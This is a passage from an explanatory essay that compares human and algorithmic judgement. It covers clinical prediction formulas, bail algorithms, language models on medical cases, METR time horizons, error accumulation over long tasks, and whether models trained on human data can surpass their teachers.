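| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
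| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses by a fixed rule | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

For the psychiatric patients, random weights did about as well as the psychologists' own (.30 against .31). For predicting grades, random weights did better than the Oregon students' own (.51 against .43). Dawes concluded that such judges were not "following valid principles but following them poorly", or at least that their principles were no better than any others that pointed the right way. The experts contributed their knowledge of which information mattered and in which direction.

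Random weights work because different weighted sums of the same information tend to rank people similarly. Suppose one formula counts a test score twice and a grade once, while another does the reverse. Even if scores and grades are unrelated, the two formulas' results correlate at .80. If students with high scores also tend to have high grades, the correlation is higher.

These results partly support the steadiness claim, since arbitrary weights beat people in four of the five studies and matched them in the fifth. But steadiness cannot explain why the equal-weights formula scored .60 and the model of the Oregon students scored .43, since both were equally consistent. The students' weights were worse, and rest would not have improved them.

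People can also do everything the formula did. They can add up equally weighted scores with a pencil, and a psychologist could apply Goldberg's 1965 formula in under a minute. In these studies, people who used their intuition did worse than a method that people had invented and could have used themselves. A best-effort baseline that let people use the method would close the gap completely.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later reports of job performance. The psychologists' accuracy was .17, .16 and .13 in three samples, while applying random weights consistently to the seven ratings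 gave average accuracies of .18, .34 and .24.

They also drew new random weights for every candidate, which imitates a judge with no consistent policy. Accuracy fell by about half, to .09, .16 and .12. In two of the samples, trained psychologists did about as well as these changing weights and worse than all 10,000 sets of random weights that were applied consistently.

Yu and Kuncel attribute the psychologists' poor predictions to inconsistency, and a steady policy that counted all seven qualities in the candidate's favour would probably have done better. But between 23 and 30 psychologists took part in each sample, and each psychologist saw only some of the candidates. If one was always strict and another always lenient, or one cared mostly about leadership and another about judgement, their combined ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist was consistent. Having everyone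 rate the same cases, as Meehl did, avoids this problem.

In both studies, the experts may also have had information that the formulas lacked. The psychologists, for example, may have seen candidates' résumés and met them in person. In Meehl's classic example, an observer who knows that someone has just broken a leg should overrule a formula's prediction that the person will go to the cinema. Such facts help experts only when they are real and important. Yu and Kuncel argue that they are rare, and that people too often think they have found one. In their data, any extra information the psychologists had did not make up for their errors.

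### Judges and bail

Bail hearings allow a similar comparison, with a modern algorithm and far more cases. Judges in New York must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law they may consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's record and current charge who would fail to appear.

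The judges released 73.6% of defendants. The researchers estimate that failures to appear would have fallen by 24.7% if the algorithm had released the same share but chosen those with the lowest predicted risk. Many of the judges' errors involved people with obviously risky records. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The algorithm also beat each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so a few bad judges do not explain the result.

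To test for inconsistency, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" ranks defendants by how likely judges are to release someone with the same recorded characteristics, and releases those at the top of the list. It is Goldberg's method with a more flexible formula. The predicted judge did better than the real judges by a wide margin, even though judges see things that no database records. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they mostly made their decisions worse.

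This is good evidence that inconsistency made the judges' decisions much worse, but the predicted judge also removes some things that rest would not. It learned from many judges together, so it averages out differences between strict and lenient ones. It also ignores anything missing from the data, including things a judge may respond to in the same way every time. Kleinberg and colleagues mention mood as a possible source of the errors, but also the defendant's appearance. Rest would not stop a judge from always trusting well-dressed defendants.

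The most serious objection to the 24.7% estimate is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But if gang tattoos predicted trouble and judges jailed everyone who had one, released defendants would be safer than jailed defendants with similar records, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

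Two checks reduce this worry. Most of the algorithm's gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known. The researchers also tested a worst case by assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have failed to appear. The algorithm still kept 58% of its gain, a reduction of about 14% in failures to appear.

Judges may also care about things other than attendance, such as violence or racial fairness. But choosing which defendants to jail by their risk of not appearing would still have reduced arrests for violent crime by 15%, and the share of minority defendants in jail would have stayed about the same (90.1% compared with 88.9%). These other aims are therefore unlikely to explain much of the algorithm's lead.

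### Doctors and language models

Bail judges decide real cases during a working day. Doctors in studies usually work through written cases away from their patients, so a long shift is less likely to explain a low score. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that later models have surpassed. An earlier version (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) had the title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the published title leaves out "superhuman".

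The largest gap appeared in five cases about what to do next for a patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors who could consult their usual reference sources. Doctors who could also consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%. Lapses of attention alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the scoring scheme came from a panel of 25 physicians, so the model could not show knowledge that doctors as a group lacked. Its higher score means that it came closer than individual doctors did to what the panel agreed a good answer should contain.

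On another set of 20 cases, graders used a ten-point scale to score how well each written answer documented its reasoning. The model received full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors did so on 28 of 80. But the scale rewards thorough writing, which gives an advantage to a model that doesn't tire. On the same cases, the model's lists of possible diagnoses did not include significantly more of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

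The result was less certain on six unpublished cases, which no model could have memorised. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual resources. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, Brodeur and colleagues estimated a lead of 20 points, but the margin of error just included zero. GPT-4 alone had scored 92%, yet doctors who could consult it scored only 76%. If slips were the doctors' main problem, GPT-4 should have helped them catch many of them. But the doctors may have distrusted its advice or asked it the wrong questions.

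In five cases, 553 doctors and other practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Their estimates varied much more than the model's, which was the clearest sign of noise. Since each person answered separately, this spread combines disagreement between practitioners with each one's own inconsistency. Measuring how much the spread reduced their accuracy would require repeated or pooled answers, as with Goldberg's psychologists.

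Written cases are also artificial. Clinicians select and tidy up the details, often for teaching, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that this may make the models look better than they are. They therefore also tested o1 on 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each gave a second opinion at three stages, and two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model received only the health records available at the time. Neither the model nor the physicians could use what a doctor at the bedside would see or hear, such as how distressed the patient was.

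When patients had just arrived and little was known about them, the model found the right diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the numbers were 62 for the model and 60 and 53 for the physicians. The model's lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine patients to two, which was smaller than the seven-patient gap between the physicians. The graders also often disagreed, giving the same score to only 54% of the answers.

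In this comparison, each physician worked alone and had one attempt at each patient. If the two physicians' misses on arrival were independent, at least one of them would have been right for about 59 of the 76 patients, eight more than the model. If they tended to miss the same patients, the number could be as low as 42. Each answer was a list of possible diagnoses, so the physicians could have pooled their knowledge by merging their lists, though the merged list would have been longer. Counting the patients for whom either physician was right would show whether the model's lead on arrival survives pooling.

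## Are AI systems themselves consistent and tireless?

Goldberg's formula gives the same result each time someone enters the same test scores, and the algorithm that ranked New York defendants is just as repeatable. Language models are not, although the claim that AI's advantage is its consistency assumes that all AI systems are. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and success rates fall as tasks get longer, even though the models don't tire.

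### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 90% and 10%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token. A single different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each later probability from all the text so far.

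The answers often differ even at temperature zero, when they should be identical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to details such as rounding. Computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

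Answers also depend on wording, so an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly may fail on "end my plan". During a long task, the model's input keeps growing and includes everything the model has already written, even its mistakes. Starting again with an empty history removes those mistakes from the input, much as sleep relieves a person's fatigue.

### How often repeated runs agree

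Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, measured this variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, which required web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. Each model tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

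If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four have the same outcome, and 0.04 if three do. The average over tasks was low for every model. This measure does not account for accuracy, so a model that always failed would have perfect consistency.

Better models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the match between a model's stated confidence and its results into one score. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Most models coped well when the experimenters made their tools fail, but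 rephrasing the instructions made many do worse. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and does not cover models released in the second half of 2026.

Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggest that models often fail the same task on every attempt, so low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that most failures are lapses another attempt would fix. METR times human experts on software tasks, then has each AI agent attempt the same tasks about six times. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near that length, from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another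 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. An agent's success therefore depends more on which task it gets than on whether it has a good or bad run.

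In the terms used for people, GPT-5 had lapses in reliability on the third of tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and it probably lacked the competence for most of the third it always failed. Six attempts can't show that any single task was beyond its competence, because an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six 53% of the time.

An agent can also fail six times in six different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates repeated mistakes from scattered ones by splitting a model's error into two parts:

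error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have the same total error, but variance's share of it, which the paper calls "error-incoherence", is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The paper reports that this share rises as models spend longer reasoning and acting, even among tasks of similar difficulty. In an artificial test environment, variance also came to make up most of the error as models grew larger. If this holds generally, language models' errors become more like human noise as tasks get longer, and the models are least consistent on long tasks, where endurance should matter most.

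### Small errors over many steps

The 100-step calculation applies to machines too. A machine that is 99% accurate at each step gets all 100 steps right only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% accuracy it does so 90% of the time. The number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error rises from 69 to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets it complete tasks ten times as long. A machine may therefore seem to have far more endurance than a person when it is only slightly more accurate at each step.

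The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322*h*, about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

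This curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts they should be about three times shorter.

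The mismatch was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. The estimate on METR's original suite was 4 hours and 49 minutes. From that estimate, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts a 6% failure rate on 27-minute tasks, and the measured rate was 20%.

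### What the mismatch means

One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent might often misunderstand a task at the start but be fairly unlikely to fail once it is under way. Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate for this reason in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He accepted a reanalysis based on the more flexible curve S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and the failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

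Even this does not fully explain Opus 4.5. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord was puzzled that the estimated *k* for Opus 4.5 was close to that of other models, and suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

Another explanation is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set would be 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon would be 38 minutes, about a quarter as long. That ratio is below 0.322 even though the agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Some short tasks are hard for the agent, which lowers its 80% horizon, and some long tasks are easy.

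Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't separate the two explanations, no matter how precisely researchers measure them, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate on a task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task of twice the length. The curve for two successes should therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted toward shorter tasks by exactly one doubling of task length. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the shift should be at least one doubling.

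In METR's newer data the typical shift was 0.66 of a doubling, and no model was clearly above one in either dataset. For the five strongest models in the older data the shift was clearly below one, which suggests that their failure rate rises during a task. That result is fragile, because when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that people had timed, none of the ten strongest models was clearly below one. Difficulty may also grow faster than human working time, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the failure rate during a task. Zhao's method also relies on several assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data.

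For Opus 4.5, then, the gap between 93 and 27 minutes, together with the high share of unanimous runs, probably means that some fairly short tasks were hard for the model. The gap is not evidence that the model became more reliable as it worked. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a small difference in the success rate can change the measured horizon a lot, so the 27-minute figure is uncertain.

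METR's human testers seemed to hold up better on long tasks than the AI agents did. Ord observed that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6% rather than 0.4% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data pool people of different ability, and a mixture of strong and weak workers produces a slowly falling curve, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does. The data are therefore weak evidence that people have more endurance, and they don't suggest that machines do.

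### The newest horizons

Measured time horizons have grown rapidly since Opus 4.5. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which alone raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential growth continued for some abilities.

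METR stresses that its time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long people need, and that agents usually finish several times faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work for 16 hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task either, because a thousand people could solve them separately. METR does not report 99% horizons, which would matter most for judging consistency. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

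METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that OpenAI's records of its own staff's work show much shorter 80% horizons than METR's trend suggests, and that from June to October those horizons grew more slowly than the trend. Real work depends on background knowledge and unstated aims, so part of this gap may arise because AI systems lack information, not because they are inconsistent.

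### Long tasks with a known method

To measure endurance on its own, researchers need tasks that get longer without getting harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models still failed when the tasks became long enough. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning", and the length of the context alone did not explain it.

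Language models do worse when their own errors become part of their input. This is their closest counterpart to fatigue, though a tired person does worse because of time spent working. Larger models were no less prone to this effect. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were less affected, and could also carry out much longer tasks in one turn.

Written reasoning seems to matter for newer systems as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's 2026 flagship model without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and estimated its 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because the model solved nearly all the tasks, and the tasks were not METR's. Even so, METR's horizons for recent models that write out their reasoning are many hours long.

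Researchers have disputed whether such failures come from poor execution or poor reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' reasoning collapses when problems become too complex. Critics such as Alex Lawsen replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

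Small errors could also produce an apparent collapse, even if a model applies the method equally well to puzzles of every size. If it gets each move right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about three times in 100,000.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The researchers asked models for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varied *c*. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not repeat a memorised solution, and gave them an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary, find the last 1, and count its position from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. As *c* increased, accuracy fell along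 the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. This fit doesn't rule out every other cause, but it weakens the claim that these failures show a collapse of reasoning. On this puzzle the models were competent but unreliable, which is how the steadiness claim describes people.

### Failures that more attempts would not fix

Other failures are too regular to be lapses. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2025) gave letter puzzles to adults, children aged 7 to 9, and four language models, including ChatGPT. In a typical puzzle, "ab" changes to "ac", and the solver must work out what "gh" becomes. The researchers then used the same rules in puzzles with the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of symbols. The University of Amsterdam reports that children averaged 67% and did better with the symbols than with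 familiar letters. The models averaged 34% and sometimes fell below 20% with the symbols.

Random lapses would be equally likely with any alphabet, but the models' difficulty depended on the alphabet, so they probably lacked a general grasp of the rule. Stevenson concluded that they mainly recognise patterns in situations they already know. The study was published in December 2025, so it does not cover models released since, and similar failures on other puzzles have not lasted long.

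The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests also use unfamiliar puzzles that people find manageable. In the first version, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on it. The third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, puts the solver into small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which is too low to be explained by lapses. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

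That last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it.

### Steadiness from checking

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the clearest demonstration that software can supply consistency. Its system completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing this in one unchecked attempt, the model would have to average no more than about one error in every 1.5 million moves.

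The system gave each move to a separate agent, so no agent had a long history of earlier errors to read. For every move it collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes, *k*, and it discarded answers that showed warning signs. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree, the right one wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

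If *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the whole puzzle without an error about 34% of the time, and requiring a lead of four would do so about 99% of the time. The extra vote makes this much difference because it divides the chance of an error on each move by 99.

Like any majority vote, this method can make a model more accurate than the individual people whose work it learned from if they make different mistakes, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them share. It would not have helped the models that misread the symbol alphabet, and it would not fix the repeatable weakness that human players have exploited in Go programs.

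The Tower of Hanoi also suits this treatment unusually well, because people already know the method and each move is a separate small problem. METR's typical long task is closer to debugging a complex program, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Other tasks have answers that can't be checked quickly. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

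A language model has some steadiness of its own, since its millionth answer can be as good as its first if it starts each time from a clean history. Over a long task, most of the steadiness comes from external checks on its work, which people can use too. Suppose two clerks work separately through a 100-step calculation, each with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. They compare results after every step and redo any that differ. Even if their slips always matched, so that they never noticed when both slipped at the same step, their chance of a correct result would be 99%, compared with 37% for one clerk working alone.

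## Can a model trained on human work reason better than the people it learned from?

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Although this training favours whatever matches the text, a model that copies many people can do better than any of them, because their individual mistakes cancel out. This makes the model more consistent than the people it copies, but doesn't correct the mistakes they share. To correct those, it has to learn from something other than human examples, such as a program that checks its answers.

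### How copying can beat the people copied

The earlier figures for majority votes on yes-or-no questions apply to people too. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (34.6%), four (25.9%) or five (7.8%) of them are right. With 101 judges, the majority is right 98% of the time. No judge has learned anything or reasoned any better, so the whole gain is consistency. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 32% with five judges and 2% with 101.

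Predicting text can produce a similar vote. If 60% of writers answer a question "yes", a model that predicts them well gives "yes" a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model is right about as often as a typical writer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator can't beat the best writer it learned from at this setting, because its average score is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that every writer is equally likely to answer any given question. But at a temperature near zero, the model always answers "yes", as a majority vote would.

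The right answer can get the most votes even when most people are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. If 30% of people know the year of a battle and the rest spread their guesses evenly over ten other years, the right year gets 30% of the votes and each wrong year gets 7%.

A model can outperform the person it learned from, even if it learned from only one, when that person's errors are random. Goldberg's models of individual clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that imitates a single expert and is sampled at low temperature.

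### Chess models that outplayed their examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using a collection of about a billion games from the online server Lichess. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without access to the rules or the board. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

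At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the available points, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared.

The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random blunders, so removing the blunders leaves a 1500 player. A 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way, presumably because 1500 players share more of their mistakes. In positions that came up over 100 times in a sample of games, moves varied less when the cap was higher, but these positions come mostly from openings and endings, so this is indirect evidence.

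For the model with a cap of 1000, the researchers also used Stockfish to estimate how much each low-temperature move improved the chance of winning. The average gain was only about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

The experiment fits the steadiness claim well. A group of 1000-rated players choosing each move by majority vote might also have played at 1500, although nobody tested this. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

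### Finding the right expert and combining skills

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways a model can surpass the experts it imitates. Besides removing noise, it can select the right expert for each question or combine what different experts know. To test all three, the researchers built a network of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could already know. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of the network, wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs.

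In one test of noise removal, each expert had the right answer to only 20% of the questions and a random false answer to the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% correctly, because the experts' false answers rarely matched.

In the test of selection, the experts had specialities, and some knew only 1% of the facts. The model became almost perfectly accurate when it learned from enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that copies whoever usually writes about a subject will tend to copy someone who understands it. Selection therefore drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. With two experts, the model can surpass both only if the one who is better on a question also tends to write more about it.

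The model had more difficulty with questions that required combining two facts from different experts' fields, such as a composer's birthplace and the name of that town's mayor. It had seen 80,000 examples of two-fact questions that a single expert could answer. It got 34% of the cross-field questions right, while guessing from which names tend to appear together got 20%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

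Selection and combination both go beyond consistency. Selection gives a model a wider range than any one teacher has. A lawyer who doesn't know cryptography would not learn it by resting, but a group of people could match the model's range by letting the right member answer each question. Combination produces answers that none of the teachers had, so a group could not match it by collecting its members' separate answers. They would have to talk to each other or look up both facts, which people can do with time and a library.

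Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover the discovery of skills that no teacher had. Without such discovery, a model could still outperform every individual, but a well-organised group of people could in principle do the same.

### Mistakes that people share

A vote keeps any mistake that most people make. For example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the certain $500. Another group imagined receiving $2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most gambled. But both choices are between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so people were responding to whether the question described gains or losses.

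Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked language models from 2023 and 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as judgements of probability. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. On preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

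Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to share people's preferences, while more data and computing power help models find statistical truths. They did not test either explanation.

The models may also have read the answers, because many of these questions are famous. But a second task used new series of numbers from a random process. When people predict how such a series will continue, they tend to overestimate how lasting a recent rise is. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones were about right. So at least some of the larger models' advantage on beliefs seems real.

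Some newer models still have the bias. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on a similar task. In one version, past values contained no information about future ones, so the model had no reason to change its forecast. For each point the model raised its forecast, the forecast was on average 0.46 points too high. The bias was weaker when changes in the series lasted, as it is in people.

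They then trained the model on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts, which they calculated from the process that generated the numbers. On new series, the overshoot fell from 0.46 to 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Telling models to be rational helped only modestly in Bini and colleagues' study. The bias could therefore be corrected, but doing so took examples that were better than human judgement.

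Asking several companies' models and averaging their answers may not help much either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size and any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the variance in the errors:

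*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

For these three models the share is 85%, compared with 33% for three independent forecasters. The 85% figure overstates how much the models' biases overlap, because some events surprise everyone. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount.

Spiro also argues that the models inherited their biases from people. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors varied by topic in a similar way to the models' later errors, with a correlation of 0.87. But there were only five topics, so this could be chance, and the similarity disappeared on questions resolved after the release.

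### Learning from checked answers

Gao and colleagues corrected their model by replacing human judgements with calculated answers. Learning from outcomes had the same advantage in Goldberg's data, where the weighted sum that best fitted the actual diagnoses was much more accurate than the sums fitted to the psychologists' judgements.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers goes further, because nobody has to write out the solution. The model attempts a problem several times. A program checks each final answer against an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem until a later attempt succeeds.

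The rewards don't depend on whether a solution resembles what a person would write. But the model generates the solutions itself, so researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

### Does it add ability?

Yue and colleagues found that untrained models overtook trained ones when both had hundreds of attempts, and they argue that the training does not add ability. In one of their training runs, the success rate per attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the untrained version of a model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained version solved.

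They also found that the trained model's solutions were among those the untrained model was most likely to write, although they checked only two problems this way. By contrast, a small model that learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better than its untrained version however many attempts the two were given. In these experiments, imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, but reinforcement learning did not.

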